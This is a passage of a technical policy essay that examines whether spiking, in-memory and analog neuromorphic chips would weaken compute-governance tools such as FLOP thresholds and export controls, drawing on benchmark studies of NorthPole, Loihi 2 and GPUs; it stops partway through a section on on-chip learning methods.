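# What successful neuromorphic computing would mean for compute governance

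## Neuromorphic chips and computing power as a policy lever

Neuromorphic computing uses chips designed on principles borrowed from the brain. These chips usually have memory beside their arithmetic circuits, and many do work only when a signal arrives. Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the chips, electricity and arithmetic that AI needs. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. Officials wrote these rules when large AI models ran on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. Neuromorphic hardware computes differently, so it is unclear whether the rules would still work if it succeeded.

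*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* distinguishes between "compute" as computing hardware and "compute" as the number of operations a task takes. Engineers count operations in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Laws on AI models set limits in FLOP, while export rules for chips set limits in FLOP/s.

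### How a GPU multiplies matrices

Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication. Each layer of a neural network holds a grid of numbers called weights. To process an input, the chip multiplies each input number by the weights in the corresponding row and adds up the products in each column. One multiplication followed by one addition is a multiply-accumulate, which by convention counts as two operations.

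The GPU stores the weights in memory chips next to its processor. It copies a small block of weights and a block of inputs into memory on the processor itself. Circuits called tensor cores multiply the two blocks and add the products to running totals. The GPU repeats this with the next pair of blocks until the totals are complete, then writes them to the memory chips.

Fetching data from memory is slow compared with arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, can perform about 10^15 multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers but can read only 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) calculates that the H100 must therefore perform about 299 multiply-accumulates for every byte it moves, or its tensor cores sit idle. Multiplying large matrices takes enough arithmetic per byte to reach this threshold. For two square matrices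 with N rows each, multiplication takes N³ multiply-accumulates but moves only about 3N² bytes, so the work per byte is about N/3, which reaches the threshold at N ≈ 896.

A chatbot answering a single user falls far short of that. The model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU reads every weight and uses it once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the weights of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, at 16 gigabytes. An H100 takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read them and, at its full 16-bit speed, about 0.016 milliseconds to do the multiplications. Serving many users together lets the GPU do more work each time it reads the weights, but it still has to read a separate stored record of each conversation.

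Moving data also takes energy. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 1.31 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 32-bit floating-point operation on a 7-nanometer chip, compared with 250 to 450 picojoules for one access to high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI GPUs use. If each access fetches 64 bits, or four 16-bit weights, fetching one weight takes roughly 50 to 85 times as much energy as one such operation. Neuromorphic designers have tried three main ways to avoid this energy use.

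### Three families of neuromorphic hardware

Digital spiking chips run spiking neural networks, whose units send brief all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, instead of continuous numbers. Izzo, Hadjiivanov and colleagues (2022), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Sensing in Space*, describe a widely used model of such a unit, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The unit keeps a running value u, which obeys

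τ du/dt = −u + R·I(t).

Here I(t) is the incoming current, R is a resistance, and τ sets how quickly u leaks towards zero. Each arriving spike changes the current by an amount that depends on the weight of its connection. When u reaches a threshold, the unit fires a spike and resets. Suppose the threshold is 1 and each incoming spike raises u by 0.4. Three spikes in quick succession push u past the threshold, and the unit fires. If the same three spikes arrive far apart, u leaks away between them and the unit does not fire.

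This saves work in two ways. First, spikes are all-or-nothing, so the chip can add a connection's weight without multiplying it. Processing one spike at one connection is called a synaptic operation. Second, the chip performs no synaptic operation where no spike arrives.

Intel's research chip Loihi 2, a leading example, has 128 cores, each with its own memory. It supports up to about one million neurons and 120 million connections, according to *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026). *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes how a core processes a spike. One block applies the 8-bit connection weights and accumulates the results, and a second block runs a small program for each neuron and sends any new spike onward as a 24-bit message. Only non-zero messages travel between cores, according to *Neuromorphic Principles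 for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025). Loihi 2 can also send "graded" spikes, which carry a number and so require the multiplication that binary spikes avoid. If each weight took one connection, Llama 3 8B would fill at least 67 of these chips.

SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, achieves something similar with more ordinary parts. Its ARM processors, a common general-purpose design, simulate the neurons in software. Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes explained in an interview for *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that the group's systems put processors to sleep while no spikes are coming in.

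IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside computation but does not use spikes. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, discuss it together with event-driven chips, but in the language-model test they describe, NorthPole used 4-bit integers for both the weights and the values passed between layers. It therefore performed the same kind of multiply-accumulate arithmetic as a GPU, at low precision. Each NorthPole card reads its on-chip memory at 13 terabytes per second, almost four times the H100's rate, but that memory holds only 192 megabytes. The weights of the 3-billion-parameter model in that test take up 1.5 gigabytes, enough to fill eight cards, and IBM used sixteen.

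Analog in-memory computing leaves the multiplication to physics. Its usual component is the memristor, a device whose electrical resistance an operator can set and which then keeps that setting. A memristor crossbar has two perpendicular sets of wires with a memristor at every crossing. As *Running Conventional Automatic Speech Recognition on Memristor Hardware* (2025) describes it, each device's conductance (the inverse of its resistance) stands for one weight, and the inputs enter as voltages on the horizontal wires. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance times the voltage, which performs the multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same vertical wire add up, which performs the addition. The current in wire j is therefore

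I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i,

one entry of the matrix product. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, the wire carries 2 + 3 = 5 microamperes. A crossbar with 256 wires each way does the equivalent of 65,536 multiply-accumulates at once without fetching a single weight. Conductances cannot be negative, so designers typically put positive and negative weights in two separate crossbars and subtract one current from the other, as *Low-Rank-Based Approximate Computation with Memristors* (2025) sets out.

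The rest of such a machine is normally digital. Converters at the edges of the crossbar turn numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers, as *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) describes. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) warn that this conversion can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself. They also report that memristors differ from one device to the next, drift over time and wear out with repeated writing. Engineers therefore cannot simply copy weights from one analog chip to another, but have to train or at least fine-tune the network on the chip that will run it.

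Some chips cross these lines. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has neurons and connections made of analog circuits but sends its spikes digitally.

### Why compute became a policy lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for compute governance. The main technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. The paper reports that the compute used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years, and that models had become more capable as it grew. Regulators who know where large amounts of compute are concentrated therefore have a fair idea of where the most capable models will come from. Regulating only the use of finished models would be much harder, because a single copy runs on relatively few chips and a thief can take the weights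 anywhere.

Their argument depends on four properties of compute. It is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even before networking, storage and cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPU design. Patel and Singh cite a projection that Nvidia will hold 70 to 75% of the broader market for all AI accelerators through the rest of the decade.

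Five policy tools draw on these properties:

- Compute thresholds place duties on a developer whose training run exceeds a set number of operations, 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in a US order of 2023 that President Trump later revoked.
- Export controls restrict the sale of chips above a certain performance to particular countries.
- Control of chip factories works earlier in the chain, by withholding the machines that a country needs to make advanced chips for itself.
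- Power monitoring looks for large AI data centers by the electricity they consume.
- Chip tracking records where AI chips are and who owns them, and some proposals would add controls to the chip itself, such as a digital license that a regulator has to renew.

Supporters of thresholds treat an operation count as an indirect measure of danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes thresholds as a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends them as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Thresholds appeal partly because a developer can estimate the count before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

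### Three grades of success

"Successful" neuromorphic computing could mean several things, with different consequences for policy. It helps to separate three grades.

Grade 1 is cheaper or more energy-efficient inference, which means running a finished model. Neuromorphic hardware reaches this grade if it runs useful models for clearly less energy or money than GPUs do, while training, which sets a model's weights, stays on conventional chips. This would be a significant achievement, because Ulmann and colleagues note that inference at scale can account for more than 90% of total energy and cost. They name it as the primary target for in-memory computing.

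Grade 2 is cheaper training at frontier scale, meaning the scale of the largest and most capable models of the day. Developers would still use backpropagation, today's standard learning method, which works backwards from a network's errors to find how each weight should change. They would do roughly as much computation as now, but on hardware that does it at lower cost.

Grade 3 is a new, brain-like learning method that needs far less computation to reach the same capability. One candidate is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that adjusts a connection according to the timing of the spikes on either side of it. Loihi and BrainScaleS-2 can already change weights on the chip while a network runs, but Izzo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that rules of this type did not scale well beyond shallow networks. Ordinary software research already reduces the computation needed for a given capability,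 and Grade 3 would speed up that reduction. According to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms for language models and image classification have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months.

Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when each unit of compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data center. The grades would affect these conditions differently. Grade 1 would make computation cheaper only for running models. Grade 2 would also make training cheaper and might reduce the size of the facility needed. Grade 3 would reduce the amount of compute a capability takes.

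### The central argument

The argument that neuromorphic computing would undermine compute governance has the following steps.

1. Neuromorphic chips become competitive with GPUs, at one of the three grades, and developers adopt them for serious AI work.
2. Spikes and analog currents are not floating-point operations, so work on these chips does not count towards compute thresholds, however capable the model.
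3. Export controls rate chips by measures that suit GPUs, so neuromorphic chips cross borders freely.
4. Manufacturers outside today's concentrated supply chain can make the chips, on older production lines or with memristors.
5. The chips use so little electricity that a large training run no longer stands out.
6. Registries and built-in controls cover conventional AI chips and leave neuromorphic ones out.
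7. Cheaper computation brings dangerous capabilities within reach of more developers than regulators can watch.
8. Regulators do not rewrite the rules in time, or find nothing to put in their place.
9. Compute governance loses its hold on AI development.

Kashif and colleagues press the points about thresholds and exports. They call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to event-driven chips and warn that export controls based on such thresholds may miss neuromorphic hardware entirely. (They gloss FLOPs as operations per second, although the EU and US training thresholds they cite count the total for a training run.)

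Steps 2 to 6 each concern one tool, and each step can be true or false independently of the others. For example, if the operation count misses spikes but the chips still come from TSMC, thresholds weaken while control of the factories remains. The full conclusion follows only if all five tools fail and the rules stay as they are.

Sastry and colleagues disputed the argument in a 2024 footnote. They wrote that neuromorphic chips are mainly useful for inference and would probably still depend on the silicon supply chain in the short term. They also thought developers would still need computing power to build AI systems, even with more efficient hardware of any kind.

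## What neuromorphic hardware does with large models today

The evidence for Grade 1 (cheaper or more energy-efficient inference) comes from a few research systems. The largest language model tested on them has 8 billion parameters.

The usual measure is energy per token, the electricity a system spends on each token it generates. A watt is one joule per second, so

energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second.

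A system that draws 100 watts and generates 50 tokens per second uses 2 joules per token. Some published figures cover only the accelerator cards, while others also include the server's processors and fans. Energy per token also doesn't reflect how long each user waits.

### NorthPole's 72.7-fold advantage

*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports the NorthPole test already mentioned, which ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 cards in one server, with mostly 4-bit weights and activations (the values passed between layers). The server handled 28 conversations at once, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token reply. It generated 28,356 tokens per second, and each user waited just under a millisecond per token. Together the cards drew 672 watts, which works out to 0.024 joules per token,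 not counting the rest of the server.

The IBM team ran the same model on four types of Nvidia GPU, with 4-bit weights but 16-bit activations, because it knew of no GPU software for 4-bit activations. An H100 with one user generated 406 tokens per second. At the 700 watts the team assigned to it, that is 1.72 joules per token, 72.7 times NorthPole's figure. Kashif and colleagues rely on this ratio in their case against FLOP-based rules. But the ratio compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one, as the labels in their chart show.

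The number of users matters because of batching, which means generating the next token for several users in the same step. With W bytes of weights, which the users share, K bytes of stored conversation per user, and B users, a GPU reads

W/B + K

bytes for every token it generates. In IBM's test W was about 1.5 gigabytes, and the model's dimensions imply a K of about 0.12 gigabytes for a full conversation stored at 16 bits. One user therefore costs the GPU about 1.6 gigabytes of reading per token, and sixteen users cost it about 0.21 gigabytes each. According to *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026), energy per token depends on both the bytes read and the time taken. Batching also spreads a GPU's fixed energy use over more tokens, as *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found on H100 and H200 GPUs.

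In IBM's own measurements, the H100 generated 8.2 times as many tokens per second with 16 users as with one, while each user's wait per token only doubled. The table gives the best single-card result for each GPU, along with the H100 result used for the 72.7-fold claim.

| Hardware | Users at once | Wait per token | Energy per token | Relative to NorthPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (16 cards) | 28 | 0.99 ms | 0.024 J | 1 |
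| H100 | 1 | 2.46 ms | 1.72 J | 72.7 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 ms | 0.21 J | 8.8 |
| A100 | 64 | 20.1 ms | 0.13 J | 5.3 |
| L40S | 64 | 21.3 ms | 0.12 J | 4.9 |
| L4 | 64 | 46.3 ms | 0.052 J | 2.2 |

Even the slowest of these, the low-power L4, gives each user more than 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. For ordinary chat, then, NorthPole's advantage in this test was about 2 to 9 times. The larger ratio matters for applications that need a token every 2 or 3 milliseconds, such as software agents working through many steps. A GPU can reach that speed only with very small batches, while NorthPole reached it with 28 users.

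NorthPole's efficiency also depends on having those users. If a lone user waited the same 0.99 milliseconds per token and the cards still drew 672 watts, each token would take about 0.66 joules, only 2.6 times less than on the H100. This is a rough estimate, since idle cards would draw less power. Appuswamy and colleagues note that the 16 cards have to work as a unit and are most efficient at high throughput.

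The team could not measure GPU power at each batch size, so it used one fixed figure per card, which it concedes may make the GPUs look less efficient than they are. But NorthPole is a 12-nanometer chip and the GPUs were made on 4- to 7-nanometer processes, so a NorthPole built on a newer process would probably do better.

### The larger NorthPole system and current GPUs

IBM has since built a full rack. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes 288 cards in 18 servers, which draw about 30 kilowatts. The main test used Granite-3.3-8b-instruct, an open IBM model with 8 billion parameters, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. One copy of the model occupied 84 cards in six servers and served 28 users with 2.8 milliseconds between tokens. It generated 10,341 tokens per second while the six servers drew 10.0 kilowatts,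 so each token took about 1 joule. The paper does not compare these results with GPUs.

That is about 40 times the energy per token of the 2024 test, for a model less than three times as large. Part of the gap comes from counting whole servers. The 84 cards alone, at their allotted 50 watts each, would use 4.2 kilowatts, or about 0.4 joules per token. Idle cards probably explain much of the rest. The model is split across the cards into about 81 stages that each token passes through in turn, and each user has only one token in progress at a time. With 28 users, at most about a third of the stages can be working at once. The 2024 model had only 15 stages, so 28 users kept nearly all of them busy.

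On-chip memory limits how many users IBM's system can serve at once, because it has to hold each user's conversation record as well as the model's weights. When the team doubled the maximum conversation length to 4,096 tokens, the number of users fell to 14 and throughput halved.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of 46 models on two current Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the newer B200. Larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. At equal limits on waiting time, the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 88% of the language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. On one B200, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token in conversation at a batch size of 128 and 0.151 at 512. On long reasoning problems it used 0.312 joules per token, because longer replies need more memory and leave room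 for fewer users at once.

These figures cover the GPU alone. Chung and colleagues attribute 50 to 70% of a data center's energy use to accelerators, so including the rest would raise the best figure to between 0.22 and 0.30 joules. The B200 therefore ran a model four times the size of Granite 8B, at 16-bit precision, using roughly a quarter of the energy per token that the NorthPole servers used. NorthPole's strongest result, the 3-billion-parameter test, comes to 0.008 joules per billion parameters, compared with 0.005 for the B200. Dividing by model size is crude, but it gives no evidence that NorthPole is more energy-efficient than a current GPU running a full batch.

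NorthPole's clear lead is in how fast it serves each user. When Chung and colleagues compared the two GPUs, the strictest limit they set was 50 milliseconds between tokens, 18 times as long as NorthPole takes with the 8-billion-parameter model. Grade 1 success of this kind would get NorthPole used in fast, interactive services, but it would not necessarily lower the cost of running AI models in bulk.

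### A small language model on Loihi 2

The best-known language-model result on an event-driven chip uses a much smaller model. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* describes a 370-million-parameter model that avoids matrix multiplication. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a common scale factor, so the chip can add, subtract or skip each input instead of multiplying it. The model updates a fixed-size memory instead of using an ordinary transformer's attention mechanism, which refers back to the whole conversation.

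The team placed one of the model's 24 blocks on each of 24 Loihi 2 chips. With a single user, the system generated 41.5 tokens per second at 405 millijoules per token, which implies a power draw of about 17 watts. The baseline was an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU system for robots and other devices, running transformers of 400 and 500 million parameters at 16-bit precision. The Jetson generated 13 to 15 tokens per second at 719 to about 1,200 millijoules per token. The claim that Loihi 2 gives up to three times the throughput for half the energy comes from this comparison.

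The Loihi 2 model scored lower than the 500-million-parameter transformer, Qwen2. It averaged 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for Qwen2. The 39.6% was measured before the team adapted the model to the chip, but adapting it did not reduce its accuracy. The Loihi 2 system also left out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. Including them would have brought the total to about 31 chips.

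The paper also reports at least 14 times less energy than an H100, but that baseline looks poor. The H100 generated only 13 tokens per second with the same 370-million-parameter model, while in IBM's test an H100 with one user generated 406 tokens per second with a model eight times as large. Unoptimized software probably slowed the GPU. The H100 used less energy than Loihi 2 to read a long prompt, a task that lets a GPU process many tokens together. At 8,000 tokens, the H100 used 1.4 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2.

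The 24-chip Loihi 2 system was also inefficient at generating text, because only one chip worked at a time while the other 23 still drew power. Each block of the model had to wait for the previous one. The team had estimated from single-chip tests that the full model would use 59 millijoules per token, but the system used seven times that.

In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) retrained the same model to make better use of the chip's ability to skip zeros. Any activation within a learned distance of zero becomes exactly zero. Their most aggressive version eliminated about 80% of the multiply-accumulates, and average accuracy on their tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%.

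They then projected the speed on Loihi 2 as

sparse speed = dense speed × 1/r × 1/(0.8 + 0.2ρ),

where r is the share of multiply-accumulates that remain and ρ is the share of non-zero values sent between chips. The 0.2 reflects the 20% of throughput that the original system lost to communication. With r = 0.20 and ρ = 0.67 the gain is about 5.4 times, giving 224 tokens per second and 75 millijoules per token. Richter and colleagues have not run the sparse model on Loihi 2. Given how far the single-chip estimate missed, the projection needs a hardware test before it can count as a Grade 1 result.

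### Hala Point's operations per watt

Intel announced its largest neuromorphic machine, Hala Point, in April 2024. It fits 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it can perform up to 20 quadrillion operations per second and more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, a level it says rivals or exceeds that of GPUs.

According to a footnote, Intel ran the test by feeding random noise to a simple network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each. Engineers had removed nine out of ten connections, and only about 10% of the neurons were active at a time. The network was not a language model and performed no useful task.

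The headline figure of 20 quadrillion operations per second appears to include operations that the machine skipped. Intel also says the machine can process over 380 trillion synapses, or connections, per second. At two operations per synapse, that is 0.76 quadrillion operations per second, about one twenty-sixth of the headline figure. The larger number makes sense as a dense-equivalent count, which is the number of operations a conventional network of the same shape would perform with nothing skipped. This count fairly measures useful work only if the thinned-out network performs as well as the full one, which a test on random noise cannot show.

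### Spikes, memory and precision

Neuromorphic designs have no clear efficiency advantage on dense arithmetic, where the chip skips nothing. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) compare 8-bit efficiency in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*. SpiNNaker2, the successor to the Manchester machine, reached 2.77 trillion operations per second per watt with all its data in on-chip memory. They list NorthPole at 2.70, the Jetson Orin Nano at 2.68 and a conventional accelerator from Groq at 2.73. Only the SpiNNaker2 figure is their own measurement. If the arithmetic takes about the same energy on every platform, any large saving has to come from moving less data or skipping work.

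NorthPole saves energy by moving less data. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute its performance mainly to the bandwidth of its on-chip memory and only secondarily to low precision. The two are hard to separate because 4-bit numbers allowed a whole layer and its conversation records to fit on one card. Neither on-chip memory nor low precision requires a neuromorphic chip. Nvidia now sells the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 processors that also relies on on-chip memory and targets very small batches. Peddie reports in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* that it exceeds 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, which is almost four times the size of the largest model IBM ran on NorthPole.

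Lower precision does not always save energy. On GPUs with batches of 8 to 16, Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models used 13 to 56% more energy than 16-bit ones, partly because converting the numbers takes extra work. The 8-bit models used less energy in nearly all comparisons with batches above 64. Reducing precision can also require more training. IBM fine-tuned its 4-bit version of Granite 8B for up to two weeks on eight H100s to recover the original accuracy, so this NorthPole result also depended on conventional AI chips.

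Spiking has contributed least to the measured results. NorthPole doesn't use spikes, and the Loihi 2 language model passes 16-bit values between neurons. Before Richter and colleagues retrained the Loihi 2 model, skipping zero activations eliminated only about 10% of its multiply-accumulates. About 35% of its weights were also zero, which saved some more computation.

Results for fully spiking language models are mostly estimates. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) converted versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and estimated the energy used by one central block. The estimated energy saving fell from 85% for the smallest version to 65% for the largest, because larger versions needed more time steps to represent each input. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), a hybrid design, generated about 232 tokens per second at an estimated 0.1 joules per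 token, although its speed and power figures come from separate runs. None of these language-model results came from analog in-memory computing.

Storing all the weights on the chip also means that large models need many chips. DeBole and colleagues calculate that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, would need 440 NorthPole cards in 28 servers. At the Loihi 2 team's ratio of parameters to chips, a model of that size would need about 8,000 Loihi 2 chips, or nearly seven Hala Points. By comparison, Chung and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on a single GPU.

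## Whether neuromorphic hardware could train frontier-scale models

Most compute rules target training, so cheaper training (Grade 2) or a new learning method (Grade 3) would affect them far more than cheaper inference. So far, developers have trained the largest spiking language models on ordinary GPUs. Networks that learned on neuromorphic chips used roughly a billionth as much computation.

A conservative figure for a frontier training run in late 2026 is 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked US order. The largest runs probably exceed it.

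### What backpropagation requires

In the forward pass, a layer with weight matrix W turns its input x into Wx. The backward pass starts from the network's error and works back through the layers. At each layer the chip multiplies the incoming error δ by the same weights in the opposite direction, Wᵀδ, which gives the error for the layer before it. It also multiplies the errors by the layer's stored inputs to find how each weight should change. Averaged over a batch of B examples, this weight gradient is

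G = (1/B) Σ_b δ_b x_bᵀ.

Each of the three products takes about one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per weight per token. This gives the usual estimate of training compute,

C ≈ 6ND,

for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data. Inference needs only the first product.

Training also takes much more memory than running a model. The chip has to keep every layer's input until the backward pass reaches that layer. It also has to store the gradients and the running averages kept by the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. In a common recipe, these averages, the gradients and the weights together take about 16 bytes per parameter, while running a 4-bit model takes only half a byte. Training an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore need 128 gigabytes before storing any layer inputs, enough to fill about 670 chips with NorthPole's 192 megabytes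 each.

Gradients also need high precision. In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer digitally and reduced the precision of one part at a time. Storing weights or activations as 8-bit floating-point numbers hardly changed the result, but storing gradients that way badly impaired training. This is because gradients from different examples can nearly cancel. If one example calls for a change of +10.0 and another for −9.9, the correct total is 0.1, and a small rounding error in either number can exceed it.

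Finally, the chips have to synchronize. No layer can update until the data has passed forward through the whole network and the error has come back, a problem that *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* calls locking. When many copies of a model train on different data, they also have to combine their gradients after each batch. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, every copy has 2 terabytes of gradients to combine per update. A spiking chip's sparse messages help little here, because most weights need some change.

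### Why spikes and analog devices make it harder

Because spikes are all-or-nothing, a tiny change to a weight usually leaves a unit's output unchanged. The derivative that backpropagation needs is therefore zero almost everywhere.

*The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware* (Renner, Sheldon and colleagues, 2021) lists several further obstacles. Connections on spiking chips carry signals one way, so the backward pass needs a second set of weights that has to stay equal to the first. Errors have to be stored separately from activations. Some chips cannot change their weights at all, and others can change them only through certain spike-timing rules. A neuron also receives information only from neurons connected to it.

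Analog crossbars handle the backward pass more easily than weight updates. Engineers can apply voltages to the other set of wires, and the same devices then compute Wᵀδ. To change a weight, they apply electrical pulses, but each pulse moves a device's conductance by at least a minimum step, so the device cannot register a smaller change. Steps up and down also differ in size. If an upward pulse adds 0.010 and a downward pulse removes 0.008, a hundred pairs that should cancel out raise the weight by 0.2.

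Noise is a greater problem in training than in inference. Engineers can tune corrections to a finished model, but Wu and colleagues point out that weights and activations keep shifting during training and that each error affects later steps. Training also wears memristors out by constantly rewriting the weights. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) names memristors' limited reliability as a bottleneck.

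### Spiking models trained on GPUs

The most common way around the derivative problem is the surrogate gradient. The network fires ordinary spikes in the forward pass, but in the backward pass the software computes gradients as if the firing threshold were a gentle slope. Izzo and colleagues describe several software packages that add this method to PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library. Developers can therefore train a spiking network on GPUs and copy the trained weights to a neuromorphic chip.

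Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, used this method to train spiking models from scratch, on computing time from the GPU cloud company Lambda. They based the models on RWKV, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, and trained non-spiking RWKV models and transformers for comparison. Spiking raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by 0.338 nats at 3 × 10^17 operations and by 0.225 nats at 10^19. The non-spiking RWKV models' loss was in turn about 0.16 nats higher than the transformers' at every compute budget.

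Those penalties mean that spiking took about 4 times as much training compute as the same design without spikes, and about 14 times as much as a transformer. I estimated these ratios by interpolating between the published results, where the spiking model at 10^19 operations did about as well as a non-spiking RWKV at 2.4 × 10^18 or a transformer at 7 × 10^17. Grade 3 would require spiking to reduce training compute. The penalty was still shrinking, but nobody knows whether that would continue. The largest spiking model in the study, with 2.44 billion parameters and 10^20 operations, had no non-spiking counterpart to compare it with.

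Other groups start from a model someone else has trained. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, into spiking models with 7 and 76 billion parameters. This took about 150 billion tokens of further training on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. By the 6ND rule, that is about 6 × 10^21 operations for the smaller model, in addition to Alibaba's original training.

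The successor, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), used even less compute. It turned Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter language model, and Qwen3-4B's vision counterpart into a second model, in less than 7,000 Nvidia A100 hours. Even at the A100's peak speed, that is less than 10^22 operations. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) reports a 1.3-billion-parameter spiking model that learned from a conventional teacher model over 25 billion tokens. That took about 2 × 10^20 operations, not counting the teacher's.

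The SpikingBrain models hardly spike during training, because each activation is stored as a spike count, a whole number that the GPU multiplies like any other. Their developers say the leak and reset of ordinary spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale GPU training, so they simplified both. A neuromorphic chip could later unfold each count into separate spikes. The SpikingBrain2.0 team simulated such a chip and found it would use 46.5% less power than an ordinary 8-bit design at 500 megahertz.

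Compute rules apply to all of these models as they would to any other GPU-trained model. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* describes a 370-million-parameter model that ran on Loihi 2, and the rules apply to it too because its low-precision weights were prepared on a GPU. Conversion, like ordinary fine-tuning, takes little compute compared with training the original model.

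### Learning on a neuromorphic chip

Renner and colleagues ran backpropagation entirely on a spiking chip, Intel's first Loihi. They kept extra copies of the output weights for the backward pass and used a ring of 12 neurons as a clock that let each layer fire at the right moment. Because spikes cannot be negative, the circuit sent each error back twice, once for each sign. After 60 passes through the data, the three-layer network recognized handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset, with 95.7% accuracy.

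Training on one image took 0.592 millijoules above the chip's background energy use, about 240 times the 0.00249 millijoules used by a stripped-down circuit that only classified images, although by the 6ND rule training takes only about three times as much arithmetic as inference. If the hidden layer was about as large as the 400-neuron input, the whole training run took between 10^12 and 10^13 operations.

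EventProp, a more efficient method, computes exact gradients for a spiking network and sends errors back only at the times when neurons fired. In *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024), Béna, Wunderlich and colleagues used it on one chip to train a network with 960 weights (5 inputs, 120 hidden neurons and 3 outputs) to tell apart three regions of a yin-yang symbol. The backward messages were 32-bit floating-point numbers, so only the forward pass used true spikes.

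Each training step took SpiNNaker2 61 milliseconds at 0.45 watts and a desktop GPU 6.6 milliseconds at 13.5 watts, so the neuromorphic chip took about nine times as long but used about a third of the energy. The comparison favors SpiNNaker2 because the network was too small to keep a GPU busy. Béna and colleagues also warn that rounding time into discrete steps causes errors that build up and probably limit the method in deep networks. For larger tasks, such as recognizing spoken commands, researchers have trained networks with EventProp on GPUs. *Efficient Event-based Delay Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) calls EventProp very efficient on that hardware.

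Other methods drop parts of backpropagation. In e-prop, every connection keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent activity at its two ends. The output sends each neuron a learning signal, and the connection's weight changes in proportion to the signal times the trace. The chip doesn't have to store the network's whole history and replay it backwards. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of learning methods (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), reports that e-prop has handled speech sounds and two Atari games, though it did somewhat worse than full backpropagation. No network trained with e-prop has matched a mainstream transformer at language modeling.

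Equilibrium propagation uses a system that settles by itself into a low-energy state, as a network of resistors does. The system first settles freely for a given input. The experimenter then nudges the output slightly towards the right answer, with strength β, and lets it settle again. If F is the system's total energy, including the nudge, the gradient for a weight θ is approximately

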